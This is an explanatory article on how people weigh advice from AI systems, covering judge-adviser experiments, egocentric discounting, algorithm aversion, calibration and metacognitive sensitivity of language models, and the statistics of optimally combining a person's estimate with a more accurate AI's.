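# Taking advice from an AI that is better than the decision maker on every trait

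## How advice taking is studied and measured

Advice taking happens when a person hears someone else's opinion about a choice before making it. Researchers in psychology and management have studied it mostly among people. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 studies and defines advice as any opinion or information that an adviser shares with a decision maker about a particular decision. The adviser can also be a computer program. Either way, the decision maker may follow the advice, ignore it or settle somewhere in between.

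Good advice used to be hard to get because experts were few, busy and expensive. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, argue that digital communication and artificial intelligence have moved the difficulty from getting advice to using it well. An AI adviser may now be right more often than the person it advises, state its confidence more truthfully, and better indicate which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Most experimental evidence on how people use advisers comes from one kind of task and a small set of measures.

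### The judge-adviser task

Sniezek and Buckley introduced the judge-adviser system in 1995; the "judge" is the decision maker. One trial in the experiments of Zonca and colleagues goes like this:

1. First opinion. Dots move inside a circle on a screen for half a second, some of them in a common direction and the rest at random. The participant marks the common direction and then states, from 0 to 100%, the chance that this answer is accurate, meaning within 10 degrees of the truth on either side. A blind guess has an 11% chance.
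2. Advice. The adviser's answer appears as a line next to the participant's own, with the adviser's confidence on the same scale.
3. Final decision. The participant marks a direction again and may keep the first answer, copy the adviser or choose a point between them.
4. Feedback. The screen shows the true direction, so the participant learns how both of them did.

The participant then repeats this dozens of times with the same adviser. In Introzzi's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration* (University of Milano-Bicocca, 2024/2025), participants do nearly the same task and also report their confidence in the final decision.

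The first step matters most for measurement because researchers can't tell how far the advice moved someone without knowing that person's first opinion. It also makes the task a little artificial, because people outside the laboratory often see the advice before forming their own view.

Other experiments use the same sequence with different questions. In many, participants estimate a number, such as the distance between two cities. In some, they choose between two options. In one experiment of *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, participants chose left or right, saw another participant's or an algorithm's choice, and could then reverse their own.

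About four in five of the studies that Kämmer and colleagues reviewed used laboratory experiments. The typical participant is a student or layperson who does not choose whether to receive advice, spends a few minutes on the decisions and earns a small payment for accuracy. The adviser is usually anonymous and has no contact with the participant before or after the study. In field research on organisations, by contrast, managers consult people they know, sometimes over months, and can lose status or reputation if they decide badly. The laboratory results therefore apply most directly to brief encounters with a source known only by its answers. Such encounters have little in common with asking a colleague for advice, but they may be fairly similar to using a program that returns a number and a confidence score.

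### Influence

The main measure is influence, which many papers call the weight of advice. It is the shift towards the advice divided by the distance between the first opinion and the advice:

influence = (final answer − first opinion) / (advice − first opinion)

Suppose a person first estimates 100, receives advice of 200 and settles on 130. The shift is 30 and the distance is 100, so the influence is 0.3. The influence would be 0 if the person stayed at 100 and 1 if they moved all the way to 200. The dot task uses angles instead of numbers.

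The ratio is unreliable when the two opinions nearly coincide. If the first estimate is 100 and the advice is 102, a final answer of 104 gives an influence of 2, which means very little. Introzzi therefore discards trials in which the two directions are less than 5 degrees apart. People also sometimes move away from the advice, and researchers commonly record these cases as 0, which raises the average slightly.

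Average influence can also hide how a person uses advice. An average of 0.3 over ten trials might come from someone who moves 30% of the way every time, or from someone who adopts the advice outright three times and ignores it seven times. *Confidence advice seeking and changes of mind in decision making* (2021) found that participants tended to accept or ignore advice wholesale, as in the second case, though individuals differed a good deal in which of the two they did more often. The two people in the example need different help, because the first always compromises by the same proportion, while the second chooses when to follow the advice and may choose well or badly.

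Binary tasks cannot capture this detail, since participants can only change their answer or keep it. The problem is worse for generative AI, whose output is often a plan or text. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) points out that users can take up some parts of such advice and leave others.

Influence measures how far a person moves towards the advice, whether or not the move improves their estimate. If the true value in the example is 180, moving to 130 cuts the error from 80 to 50, but adopting the advice fully would have cut it to 20. If the true value is 90, any move towards 200 does harm. Judging whether someone used advice well therefore requires a standard for how far they should have moved. Zonca and colleagues use a Bayesian model to set that standard and compare each observed influence with it.

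### Accuracy, calibration and sensitivity

How much weight an adviser deserves depends on the quality of both the adviser and the decision maker. The Milan experiments describe each of them, human or artificial, by three traits.

Accuracy is the share of judgments that are correct. Confidence calibration is how closely average stated confidence matches accuracy. If a person is right 60% of the time, an average stated confidence of 85% makes them overconfident by 25 percentage points, and an average of 45% makes them underconfident by 15. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence in each judgment distinguishes correct judgments from incorrect ones. Zonca and colleagues measure it as the correlation between confidence and correctness across trials, and Introzzi calls the same quantity confidence predictivity. A correlation of 0 means that high confidence does not indicate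 a correct answer.

Calibration and sensitivity both describe how confidence relates to accuracy, but they measure different things. In the invented example below, Ana and Ben make the same ten judgments and are right on the same six.

| Judgment | Outcome | Ana's confidence | Ben's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | correct | 95% | 70% |
| 3 | wrong | 70% | 40% |
| 4 | correct | 100% | 60% |
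| 5 | wrong | 75% | 80% |
| 6 | correct | 90% | 40% |
| 7 | correct | 95% | 80% |
| 8 | wrong | 65% | 50% |
| 9 | correct | 100% | 60% |
| 10 | wrong | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy | | 60% | 60% |
| Mean confidence | | 85% | 60% |
| Mean confidence when correct | | 95% | 60% |
| Mean confidence when wrong | | 70% | 60% |
| Correlation of confidence with correctness | | 0.95 | 0 |

Ana is badly overconfident and has very high sensitivity. Ben is calibrated and has none. (He would fail a stricter test of calibration, which requires that 80% of the judgments made at 80% confidence be correct. He made two of those and got one right.)

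Ana is the more useful adviser. Someone who had seen her record could ignore how high her confidence was and look only at its order, since all her judgments above 80% were correct and all those below were wrong. A listener can correct for overconfidence that is known and steady. Ben's average is accurate, but his confidence contains no information about which of his answers to accept, and no correction can supply it. Real people fall far short of Ana's record; according to Introzzi, participants in the second experiment of Zonca and colleagues had an average correlation of 0.22.

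### Egocentric discounting

The best-known finding is that people adjust their estimates too little in response to advice. Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people move, on average, around 30% of the way towards an adviser's estimate, when 50% would be appropriate if the two opinions were equally good. Researchers call this egocentric discounting, which means giving one's own opinion more weight than its quality warrants.

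The figure of 50% comes from the statistics of averaging. When two people estimate equally well and their errors are independent, the errors partly cancel, and the midpoint is the best guess. If one person's estimate has an expected squared error of 1, moving halfway towards the other's estimate reduces the error to 0.50. Moving 30% of the way reduces it to 0.58 (0.7² + 0.3²), which achieves 84% of the possible reduction. Discounting an equal's advice is therefore a mistake, but a fairly small one. The mistake grows when the adviser is better, because the best weight on the advice is then above 50%.

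In pooled data from 129 samples, with about 17,000 participants, people moved an average of 39% of the way from their own estimate toward the adviser's, although there are signs of publication bias and the true mean may be lower. They moved 48% of the way when they had reason to think the advice was of high quality, 37% when the description was neutral and 32% when it suggested low quality. Even 48% is presumably too little for an adviser introduced as an expert, since half is the right weight for an adviser who is only as good as the participant.

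Researchers have proposed several explanations for why people favour their own opinions over advice. Yaniv argues that people's own views seem better supported to them because they can inspect their own reasons but usually see only the adviser's conclusion. Trouche and colleagues (2018) dispute this. People may also overestimate their own chance of being right, which Introzzi gives as the usual interpretation. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) add that, when judging an adviser's reputation, people give more weight to the risk of bad advice than to the benefit of good advice, so they treat a middling adviser much like a poor one. Some researchers point to motives such as autonomy and a favourable view of oneself.

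Some discounting of advice is sensible in ordinary life, where an adviser may be lying or careless, or the listener may misunderstand. This probably isn't the full explanation, since Zonca and colleagues removed most of the social reasons for suspicion by using artificial advisers with stable performance and no stated motives, and their participants still overweighted their own judgments. But people might well keep discounting advice in the laboratory out of habit, even though it doesn't help them there.

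### When the adviser is an algorithm

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even though the algorithm outperforms people. Papers differ in how broadly they use the term. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) uses the narrow sense from Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), in which people discount an algorithm after seeing it err. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) applies the term to resistance for any reason, including a preference for one's own opinion. Algorithm appreciation is the opposite tendency, to follow the same advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm than from a person.

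People sometimes favour AI and sometimes favour humans, and recent meta-analyses examine when each happens. Lu, Qin and colleagues, in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, draw on 442 effect sizes and propose that people favour AI when two conditions are met: they perceive it as more capable than humans at the task, and they see no need for a personalised answer. If either condition fails, they favour humans. The first condition concerns perceived capability, so an AI that is better than humans meets it only if people believe it is better.

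A second meta-analysis, which the American Marketing Association summarises in *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, distinguishes bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from decision makers, who must accept or reject it. Earlier work had mixed the two. Bystanders showed no significant preference between human and AI content, whereas decision makers generally preferred human advice. In the association's example, people rate a health plan from an AI as highly as one from a human but are more likely to adopt the human's. The preference for human advice weakens when the decision feels remote, for instance because it has little personal relevance. A survey in which people praise an AI's answers is therefore weak evidence that they would act on them.

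This is in some tension with results from the judge-adviser task, where participants do act. In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues ran two preregistered studies designed to produce aversion. They gave participants feedback showing that the algorithm was good but imperfect, and varied only the label on identical advice. Aversion did not appear, and participants discounted the advice less when they believed that an algorithm had at least partly produced it. The kind of decision probably explains the difference. Estimation tasks have a correct answer and need no personal tailoring, so they meet the second condition of Lu, Qin and colleagues almost by design, while a health plan does not.

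The evidence on how people respond after an algorithm errs is less settled. In *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review of research on AI advisers, Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024) conclude that people tend to hold past mistakes against an AI more than against a human adviser. Darrah and colleagues looked for aversion after an algorithm had erred and did not find it. The question matters a good deal for an AI that is better than its user, because the user will still see it make mistakes.

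Most of this work compares an algorithm with another person as the source of advice. A decision maker with a superior AI instead weighs the AI's advice against their own opinion. A person can prefer algorithms to human advisers and still give both too little weight. Logg and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people used algorithmic advice more than human advice, but that this preference weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. It also weakened among experienced forecasters, who relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did and lost accuracy as a result.

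### Augmentation and synergy

Influence describes the process of taking advice, so the outcome needs separate measures. Introzzi distinguishes two, augmentation and synergy, following *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). Augmentation means that the person does better with advice than alone. Synergy means that the advised person does better than both the person alone and the adviser alone.

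Suppose a person is right on 60 of 100 cases alone and 72 with advice from an AI that is right on 80. That is an augmentation of 12 percentage points, but there is no synergy, because the person still scores 8 points below the AI alone. Copying every AI answer would have raised the person's score to 80, which is 20 points of augmentation and still no synergy. A score of 84 would count as synergy. To reach it, the person would have to correct four more of the AI's mistakes than they introduced by rejecting its right answers.

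## What it means for an adviser to be better on every trait, and why it matters

The AI in the example above is right on 80 of 100 cases, and the person it advises is right on 60. The AI is more accurate, but it might still be badly overconfident, or just as confident in its 20 wrong answers as in its 80 right ones. An adviser has comprehensive superiority when it is better than the decision maker on all three of accuracy, confidence calibration and metacognitive sensitivity. The idea comes from Introzzi, who wanted to study advisers whose competence is "comprehensively superior to the abilities of the decision maker".

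### The definition

One decision maker and the adviser separately judge the same set of cases from a single task. The adviser is comprehensively superior if, on those cases, it has higher accuracy, a smaller calibration gap (whether from overconfidence or underconfidence) and higher sensitivity. With A for accuracy, C for average confidence and S for sensitivity, the conditions are A(adviser) > A(person), |C − A|(adviser) < |C − A|(person) and S(adviser) > S(person).

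Each condition compares the adviser with a particular person, so the same program can be better on every trait than a medical student but not than the student's professor. Introzzi therefore builds a separate artificial adviser, the Enhanced Agent, for each participant. The agent is more accurate than the participant, its average confidence equals its own accuracy, and its confidence has a correlation of 0.5 with correctness, compared with an average of 0.22 for people in the earlier study. It would not be better on every trait than a participant who was perfectly calibrated or whose own correlation was above 0.5, but such participants are probably rare.

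Sensitivity is the hardest trait to compare fairly. Servajean and Servajean (2026) point out in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* that it depends on ability at the task itself, because evidence that helps with the answer also helps with judging whether the answer is right. They recommend a measure from psychology called the M-ratio, which divides the sensitivity of someone's confidence by that of an ideal observer with the same ability. A value of 1 means that the confidence uses all the available information. For taking advice, though, unadjusted sensitivity is what counts, because a person deciding whether to follow an answer benefits from informative confidence even if it is only a by-product of the adviser's accuracy.

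The correlation that the Milan group uses has a different drawback. It shrinks when an adviser is nearly always right. Suppose an adviser's confidence averages 20 points higher on correct answers than on wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 15 points within each group. The correlation is 0.55 if the adviser is right 60% of the time but only 0.28 if it is right 95% of the time, although the confidence separates right from wrong equally well. An excellent adviser could therefore fail the definition because of the measure. Many studies of language models instead use the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 when confidence is uninformative and 1 when the separation is perfect.

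### What the definition leaves out

An adviser that is better than a person on one trait may be worse on others, and accuracy is a poor guide to the rest. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) tested four small open language models on factual questions in 224,000 trials and found that the more accurate models did not have more informative confidence. On one of the two question sets, the order was nearly reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.80. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that one adviser can be better than another on one trait and worse on a second.

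Comprehensive superiority also applies to one task at a time. A program that only finds polyps in colonoscopy video could be comprehensively superior to a gastroenterologist at that task. A general chatbot might know more law and chemistry than its user and still not be comprehensively superior in either, if its confidence doesn't indicate how likely its answers are to be right in both subjects.

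A superior adviser doesn't have to be right in every case. If the person is right on 60 of 100 cases, the adviser is right on 80, and their errors are independent, the person will be right and the adviser wrong in about 12. Someone who always adopts the advice loses those 12 correct answers but gains 32 others, and so does better overall than by ignoring it. A person who could recognise some of the 12 would do better still.

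Finally, the adviser may lack information that the decision maker has. The definition compares performance, and a program can outperform a person without knowing everything the person knows. The person's extra information is still useful, and in medicine it can be very useful.

### Applying the definition to difficult cases

Whether an accurate but overconfident chatbot meets the definition depends on the user. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) measured the stated confidence of models from six laboratories on a scale from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 98% confident on average and right about 82% of the time, a gap of 16 points. It is more accurate than a user who is right 60% of the time and 70% confident, but it fails the definition because that user's gap is only 10 points. If the same user were 85% confident, the gap would be 25 points and the model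 would be better on both traits. Its sensitivity would be doubtful in either case, since almost all its answers carried a confidence between 90 and 100, which gives a user little help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

Overconfidence is easier to fix than poor sensitivity. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), developers can often correct a model's calibration afterwards by rescaling its confidence scores, but improving its sensitivity typically requires changing its architecture or training.

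A program might read scans better than a doctor on all three traits without ever having met the patient. It would be comprehensively superior at saying whether a scan shows a tumour. But when deciding whether the patient needs a biopsy, the doctor also has the history, the symptoms and the patient's wishes, so finding out who decides better would require comparing them on the biopsy decision itself. Even if the program did better in that comparison too, the doctor might still improve on its decisions in cases where the history matters. The AI's part can be narrow. In Introzzi's account of colonoscopy, the program marks a suspected polyp with a green square, while the doctor steers the instrument, keeps track of which areas they have examined and decides whether to remove what they find.

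An adviser can also be better on average but worse on one identifiable type of case. Suppose 20 of the 100 cases are of an unusual type. The adviser gets 8 of these right and the person gets 14. On the other 80, the adviser gets 72 right and the person gets 46. The totals are still 80 and 60, but a person who can recognise the unusual cases should rely on their own judgment for those and follow the adviser on the rest, which gives 86 correct answers.

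It makes sense to treat these as two tasks, since the adviser may be better on every trait at only one of them. The division is legitimate only if the person can tell beforehand which type a case belongs to. In hindsight, anyone can find some group of cases where the adviser did worse, if only by chance, and people who prefer their own opinion have a motive to look for one.

### The argument for studying such advisers

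In the earlier Milan experiments, each adviser differed from the participant on at most one trait, and most of the advisers improved participants' decisions. Introzzi therefore asks what happens when an adviser is better on every trait. Introzzi adds that AI development tends toward such advisers, so people will probably meet them soon.

The argument depends on three premises. The first is that AI systems are improving on several traits together, since otherwise few advisers would be better than the decision maker on every trait. The second is that people will keep the final decision in many fields for some time, since otherwise nobody would be taking the AI's advice. The third is that the combined effect of several traits is not simply the sum of the effects found for each trait alone. If it were, researchers could calculate it from existing experiments.

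### Confidence in current AI models

The thesis illustrates AI progress with examples such as Go, protein structure and the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. These are gains in accuracy or capability, and they do not show whether confidence has improved as well.

Several studies have measured stated confidence directly. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, asked 502 Americans and two early chatbots to predict the results of American football games. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, ran a preregistered test of 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. Two other studies set much harder tasks. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), models had to name a text's author. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What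 It Can Solve?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra 87 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis.

| Study | Who answered | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and colleagues | people | 58.7% | 60.6% | −2 |
| Cash and colleagues | ChatGPT-3.5 | 67.1% | 66.4% | +1 |
| Michael and colleagues | 11 models | 88% | 79% | +9 |
| *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 82% | +16 |
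| *Frontier models need only one text* | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 5% | +38 |
| Khaitan and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 61.7% | 10.3% | +51 |

(For the football games, stated confidence is the share of predictions that the person or chatbot expected to get right.)

The rows can't be used to rank the models, because the tasks differ so much in difficulty. Michael and colleagues show how much difficulty matters with a test called LifeEval. A model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true chance is calculated from life tables. For guesses within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. People are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on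 easy ones. Unsolved conjectures are among the hardest questions, which probably explains much of the 51-point gap.

In the football study, people's average gap is small partly because overconfident and underconfident people cancel out. The typical individual was off by 15.7 points, against 9.4 for ChatGPT-3.5, so even this old model was better calibrated than most of the people it might have advised. Its advantage in accuracy was not statistically significant. It had no advantage in sensitivity, because confidence barely separated right from wrong predictions for either people or chatbots (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024, *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*). According to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, people had one clear strength across the wider project, since only they adjusted their estimates after doing a task to reflect how it had gone.

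The best evidence that newer systems are improving comes from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On LifeEval, they were only slightly more accurate than ordinary chat models (54.2% against 52.8%, with a ceiling of 56.8%). But their average confidence was 53.5%, much closer to their accuracy than the chat models' 66.5%. The correlation between stated confidence and the true chance of being right was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models. The 0.94 is not comparable with the 0.22 for people in Milan, because the Milan figure uses the outcome of each single judgment, which is far noisier than a true probability.

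There is less human data to compare more recent models with. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) gave 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. The two best models scored 0.103 and the volunteer scored 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the result of guessing at random and stating 25% each time.

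The near tie at the top is misleading because the Brier score rewards both accuracy and well-judged confidence. The volunteer answered 70.5% of the questions correctly. Stating 70.5% confidence every time would have scored 0.208, and the volunteer's judgments of which answers to trust cut that by half. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most accurate model at 82.7%, would have scored 0.143 with constant confidence, and its actual confidence cut that by only 28%. One volunteer cannot represent people in general, but this comparison shows that a model can match a person on a combined score without being better on every trait.

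The evidence on sensitivity is the most mixed. Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5 and two other models on simple language tasks, such as detecting a deleted "the", and found M-ratios above 0.5 but below the optimum of 1. Sensitivity can also depend on when a model gives its confidence. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.50 in mathematics, no better than chance, when it gave its confidence before solving the problem, and 0.79 when it gave it afterwards. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a small case study of the unusual task of guessing authors' ages, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers in five of the six models.

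Confident mistakes are the most likely to mislead a user. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, 72% of the 167 wrong answers from six laboratories' models had a stated confidence above 80. *Frontier models need only one text* found far fewer such mistakes in two Anthropic models, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, which named the wrong author with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% and 0.4% of all answers. However, those models also tended to understate their confidence, which would itself lower these rates.

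The traits also may not keep improving together. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, notes that training on human feedback made GPT-4's probabilities less well calibrated, possibly because it favours confident responses. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that long reasoning can worsen a model's self-assessment while improving its answers, which seems to conflict with the LifeEval results. It also reports that some proprietary models have shown better sensitivity than people on particular tasks, but often in tests with fewer than 50 examples.

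According to *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), a model's confidence predicts other models' success about as well as it predicts the model's own. This suggests that confidence mostly reflects how hard a question is in general. If the same holds between models and people, an adviser will tend to have low confidence on questions that the user also finds hard, so its low confidence will give users little reason to trust themselves instead. The study compared models only with each other, so applying the result to people is a guess.

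Some present systems probably meet the definition for some people on some tasks. Predicting the results of neuroscience experiments is a plausible example. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* found that the models were more accurate than the experts, and that both groups were more accurate when they were more confident. But the researchers derived the models' confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to each version of a text, which an ordinary user would not see, and the results don't establish which group was better calibrated. None of these studies compares a current model with a good sample of people on all three traits. The evidence supports the premise well for accuracy, partly for calibration and weakly for sensitivity.

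### The human decision maker in law and medicine

Servajean and Servajean distinguish AI systems that decide alone, systems that decide jointly with people, and systems whose recommendations a person approves, refines or ignores. Highly autonomous driving belongs to the first group, so the premise that people keep the final decision is already false in some fields. In medicine, the usual example of the last group, a program flags possible abnormalities in a scan and a radiologist is responsible for the conclusion. Introzzi considers it "extremely unlikely", for ethical and legal reasons, that AI will make diagnoses without a person making the final decision, "at least for now".

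Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use, which includes being able to disregard or override an output. This duty of human oversight does not apply yet. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products that other EU rules already regulate, Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028. Holistic AI's *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't* includes medical devices in this later group and lists human oversight among the delayed duties.

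The Act's oversight duty does not yet apply, so it is not what keeps diagnosis with doctors today. Once it does apply, a person must be able to intervene, but the duty will not require a person to hear the advice and decide every case, which is what the premise assumes. A system could presumably comply while handling most cases by itself under supervision.

People can also keep the decision in name only. A radiologist who approves every output because there is no time to check it remains responsible for the result but is no longer really weighing advice. As AI systems complete longer tasks alone, a trend Introzzi describes, people will have no part in some decisions. The premise is most likely to hold in fields where a person has the authority and the time to disagree. Whether people should keep that authority is a separate question.

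### Whether the traits add up

People's response to an adviser that is better on every trait may not be the sum of their responses to one that is only more accurate, one that is only better calibrated and one whose confidence is only more informative. One reason is that the traits can push a person in opposite directions. For example, someone might be right 60% of the time but 85% confident. An adviser matched to them will also be 85% confident on average, while a calibrated adviser that is right 80% of the time will be 80% confident. The better adviser sounds less sure, so someone who goes by stated confidence might follow it less.

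People may also fail to combine cues such as accuracy and confidence. Someone who knows that an adviser is right 80% of the time still has to decide what to do with an answer it gives with 55% confidence. A global-to-local deficit, which is a failure to turn knowledge of an adviser's general quality into the right adjustment in a particular case, would do harm here. Introzzi notes that earlier research tended to study these cues separately, which hides this kind of failure.

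Even for someone who uses advice perfectly, the benefit of an adviser's accuracy depends on whether its confidence is trustworthy. The table shows how many of 100 questions a person would get right by making the best use of each adviser. Each question has several possible answers. Alone, the person gets 60 right, and their confidence doesn't indicate which ones. Their errors are independent of the adviser's.

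| | Adviser's confidence is uninformative | Adviser's confidence is informative |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser is right on 60 | 60 | 75 |
| Adviser is right on 80 | 80 | 86 |

In the top right cell, the adviser is right on 45 of 50 high-confidence answers and 15 of 50 low-confidence ones. The person follows the confident answers and keeps their own opinion on the others, which gives 45 + 30 = 75 correct answers. In the bottom right cell, the adviser is right on 68 of 70 high-confidence answers and 12 of 30 low-confidence ones, so the same policy gives 68 + 18 = 86. Higher accuracy alone adds 20 correct answers and informative confidence alone adds 15, but together they add 26, not 35. The gains overlap because a more accurate adviser makes fewer errors, so the person has fewer to avoid by checking its confidence.

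How much the combination matters depends on the use. Accuracy accounts for most of the benefit in the example, which a sceptic could take as a reason to care less about the combination, but confidence may matter more when, for instance, a system can decline to answer. Among the four models in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, how informative each model's confidence was exactly predicted the ranking of gains from leaving out low-confidence answers, and accuracy did not. A better objection is that people might respond to each trait separately, so that the effects on influence add up even though the benefits do not.

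An experiment could test this with eight advisers, one for each combination of matching or beating the participant on the three traits. Suppose influence is 0.30 with a fully matched adviser, and that better accuracy alone raises it by 0.10, better calibration by 0.02 and better sensitivity by 0.04. If these effects add up, influence with the adviser that is better on every trait should be close to 0.46, within a margin fixed in advance. A result of 0.36 or 0.60 would mean that the combination has an effect of its own. To test improvements in accuracy, the researchers would instead have to compare people with an ideal user, because even an ideal user's gains don't add up. Introzzi's experiments include only the matched adviser and the one that is better on every trait, so they can show how people treat the combination but not whether the separate effects would have predicted it.

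## How much weight a better adviser deserves

An adviser that is as good as the decision maker deserves half the weight, and a better one deserves more. How much more depends on how much better it is and how often the two make the same mistakes.

### Combining two estimates

Suppose a person and an AI each estimate a number, such as the distance between two cities, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. Let s_h be the standard deviation of the person's errors and s_a that of the AI's. These are their typical errors. The correlation between the errors, r, is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the two always miss in the same direction and in the same proportion. If the person gives the advice a weight of w and their own estimate the remaining 1 − w, the average squared error of the final answer is

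(1 − w)²·s_h² + w²·s_a² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_h·s_a

Bates and Granger (1969), who wanted to combine pairs of forecasts, worked out the weight that makes this as small as possible:

w = (s_h² − r·s_h·s_a) / (s_h² + s_a² − 2r·s_h·s_a)

This weight is on the same scale as influence.

If a person has a typical error of 10, an AI has a typical error of 5, and their errors are unrelated, the best weight for the AI's estimate is 100/125, or 0.8. If the person's estimate is 300 km and the AI's is 320 km, the person should settle on 316 km. The table shows the typical error of the final answer for this pair at several levels of influence. The last column, where r is 0.5, is used later.

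| Influence | Typical error, r = 0 | Typical error, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignoring the AI) | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.39 (the average in past experiments) | 6.4 | 7.3 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| 0.6 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| 1 (copying the AI) | 5.0 | 5.0 |

With the best weight, the person and the AI together do slightly better than the AI alone. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, the best-weighted combination of unbiased forecasts never has a larger error variance than the best single forecast. Other weights can do worse. A plain average of the two estimates gives an error of 5.6, which is worse than copying the AI. When errors are independent, a plain average beats the better estimate only if the worse one's typical error is less than about 1.7 times as large (the square root of 3), and here it is twice as large.

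In the example, the person is more accurate than the AI alone only if the weight they give its advice is above 0.6 and below 1. This range narrows quickly as the AI improves. If the AI's typical error were 1 instead of 5, the best weight would be 0.99 and the range would run from 0.98 to 1. With such an adviser, holding on to part of their own estimate could improve the person's accuracy only slightly and could reduce it a good deal.

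People rarely know the exact ratio of their own errors to an adviser's. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, worked out what happens when people misjudge it, assuming independent errors. In the example, the AI's error variance is a quarter of the person's. Someone who knows the AI is better but overrates their relative ability by a factor of three will think its error variance is three quarters of theirs. They will give the advice a weight of 0.57 and end up with an error of about 5.2, slightly worse than if they had copied the AI. More generally, Bednarik and Schultze find that weighting is the best strategy for people who know the ratio, but people who overrate themselves this much do better by choosing the better estimate outright once the adviser is substantially more accurate.

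Confidence matters because an adviser's error differs from case to case. Suppose the AI's typical error is 3 on half the cases and 6.4 on the other half, which is still 5 overall. A person who can tell the halves apart should give the AI a weight of 0.92 on the first and 0.71 on the second, which reduces the combined error from 4.5 to 4.3. Metacognitive sensitivity lets the person tell the halves apart, and calibration indicates how large the errors are in each. The gain is small here because the AI is better than the person even on its worse half.

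### When the errors are shared

The assumption that the errors are unrelated is often wrong. A radiologist and a program look at the same scan, and both may have learned from similar cases. In the example, the best weight on the advice rises to 0.875 at a correlation of 0.25 and to 1 at a correlation of 0.5, where the person's opinion deserves no weight even though it is far better than a random guess.

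If the person's typical error is 10, the AI's is 5, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the person's estimate behaves like the AI's estimate with unrelated noise added. Anyone who already has the AI's estimate can therefore learn nothing more from the person's. This happens whenever the correlation r equals s_a/s_h, the AI's typical error divided by the person's, so a more accurate AI makes the person's opinion redundant at a lower correlation. If the AI's typical error were 1, a correlation of 0.1 would be enough.

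Above that point, the weight on the person's opinion becomes negative. At a correlation of 0.75, the formula gives a weight of 1.25 to the advice and −0.25 to the person's opinion, so if the person's estimate is 300 and the AI's is 320, the best answer is 325. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) explains why. When two errors are highly correlated, both estimates are probably on the same side of the truth, with the less reliable one further away. The gap between them then indicates how far to go beyond the better one. With perfect correlation, the person's error is always twice the AI's. If the person is 20 too low, the AI is 10 too low, and moving another 10 past the AI's estimate gives the right answer.

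Hardly anyone should try this in practice. Radchenko and colleagues warn that the weights are unstable where negative values are optimal, because a small mistake about the errors can change them a lot. Forecasters usually set negative weights to zero. For the pair in the example, suppose the true correlation is 0.5 and someone estimates it from 50 shared cases. The estimate could easily fall between about 0.26 and 0.68, which would put the weight on the advice between 0.88 and 1.16. With so little data, a person can tell that their final answer should be close to the AI's estimate, but not which side of it the answer should be on.

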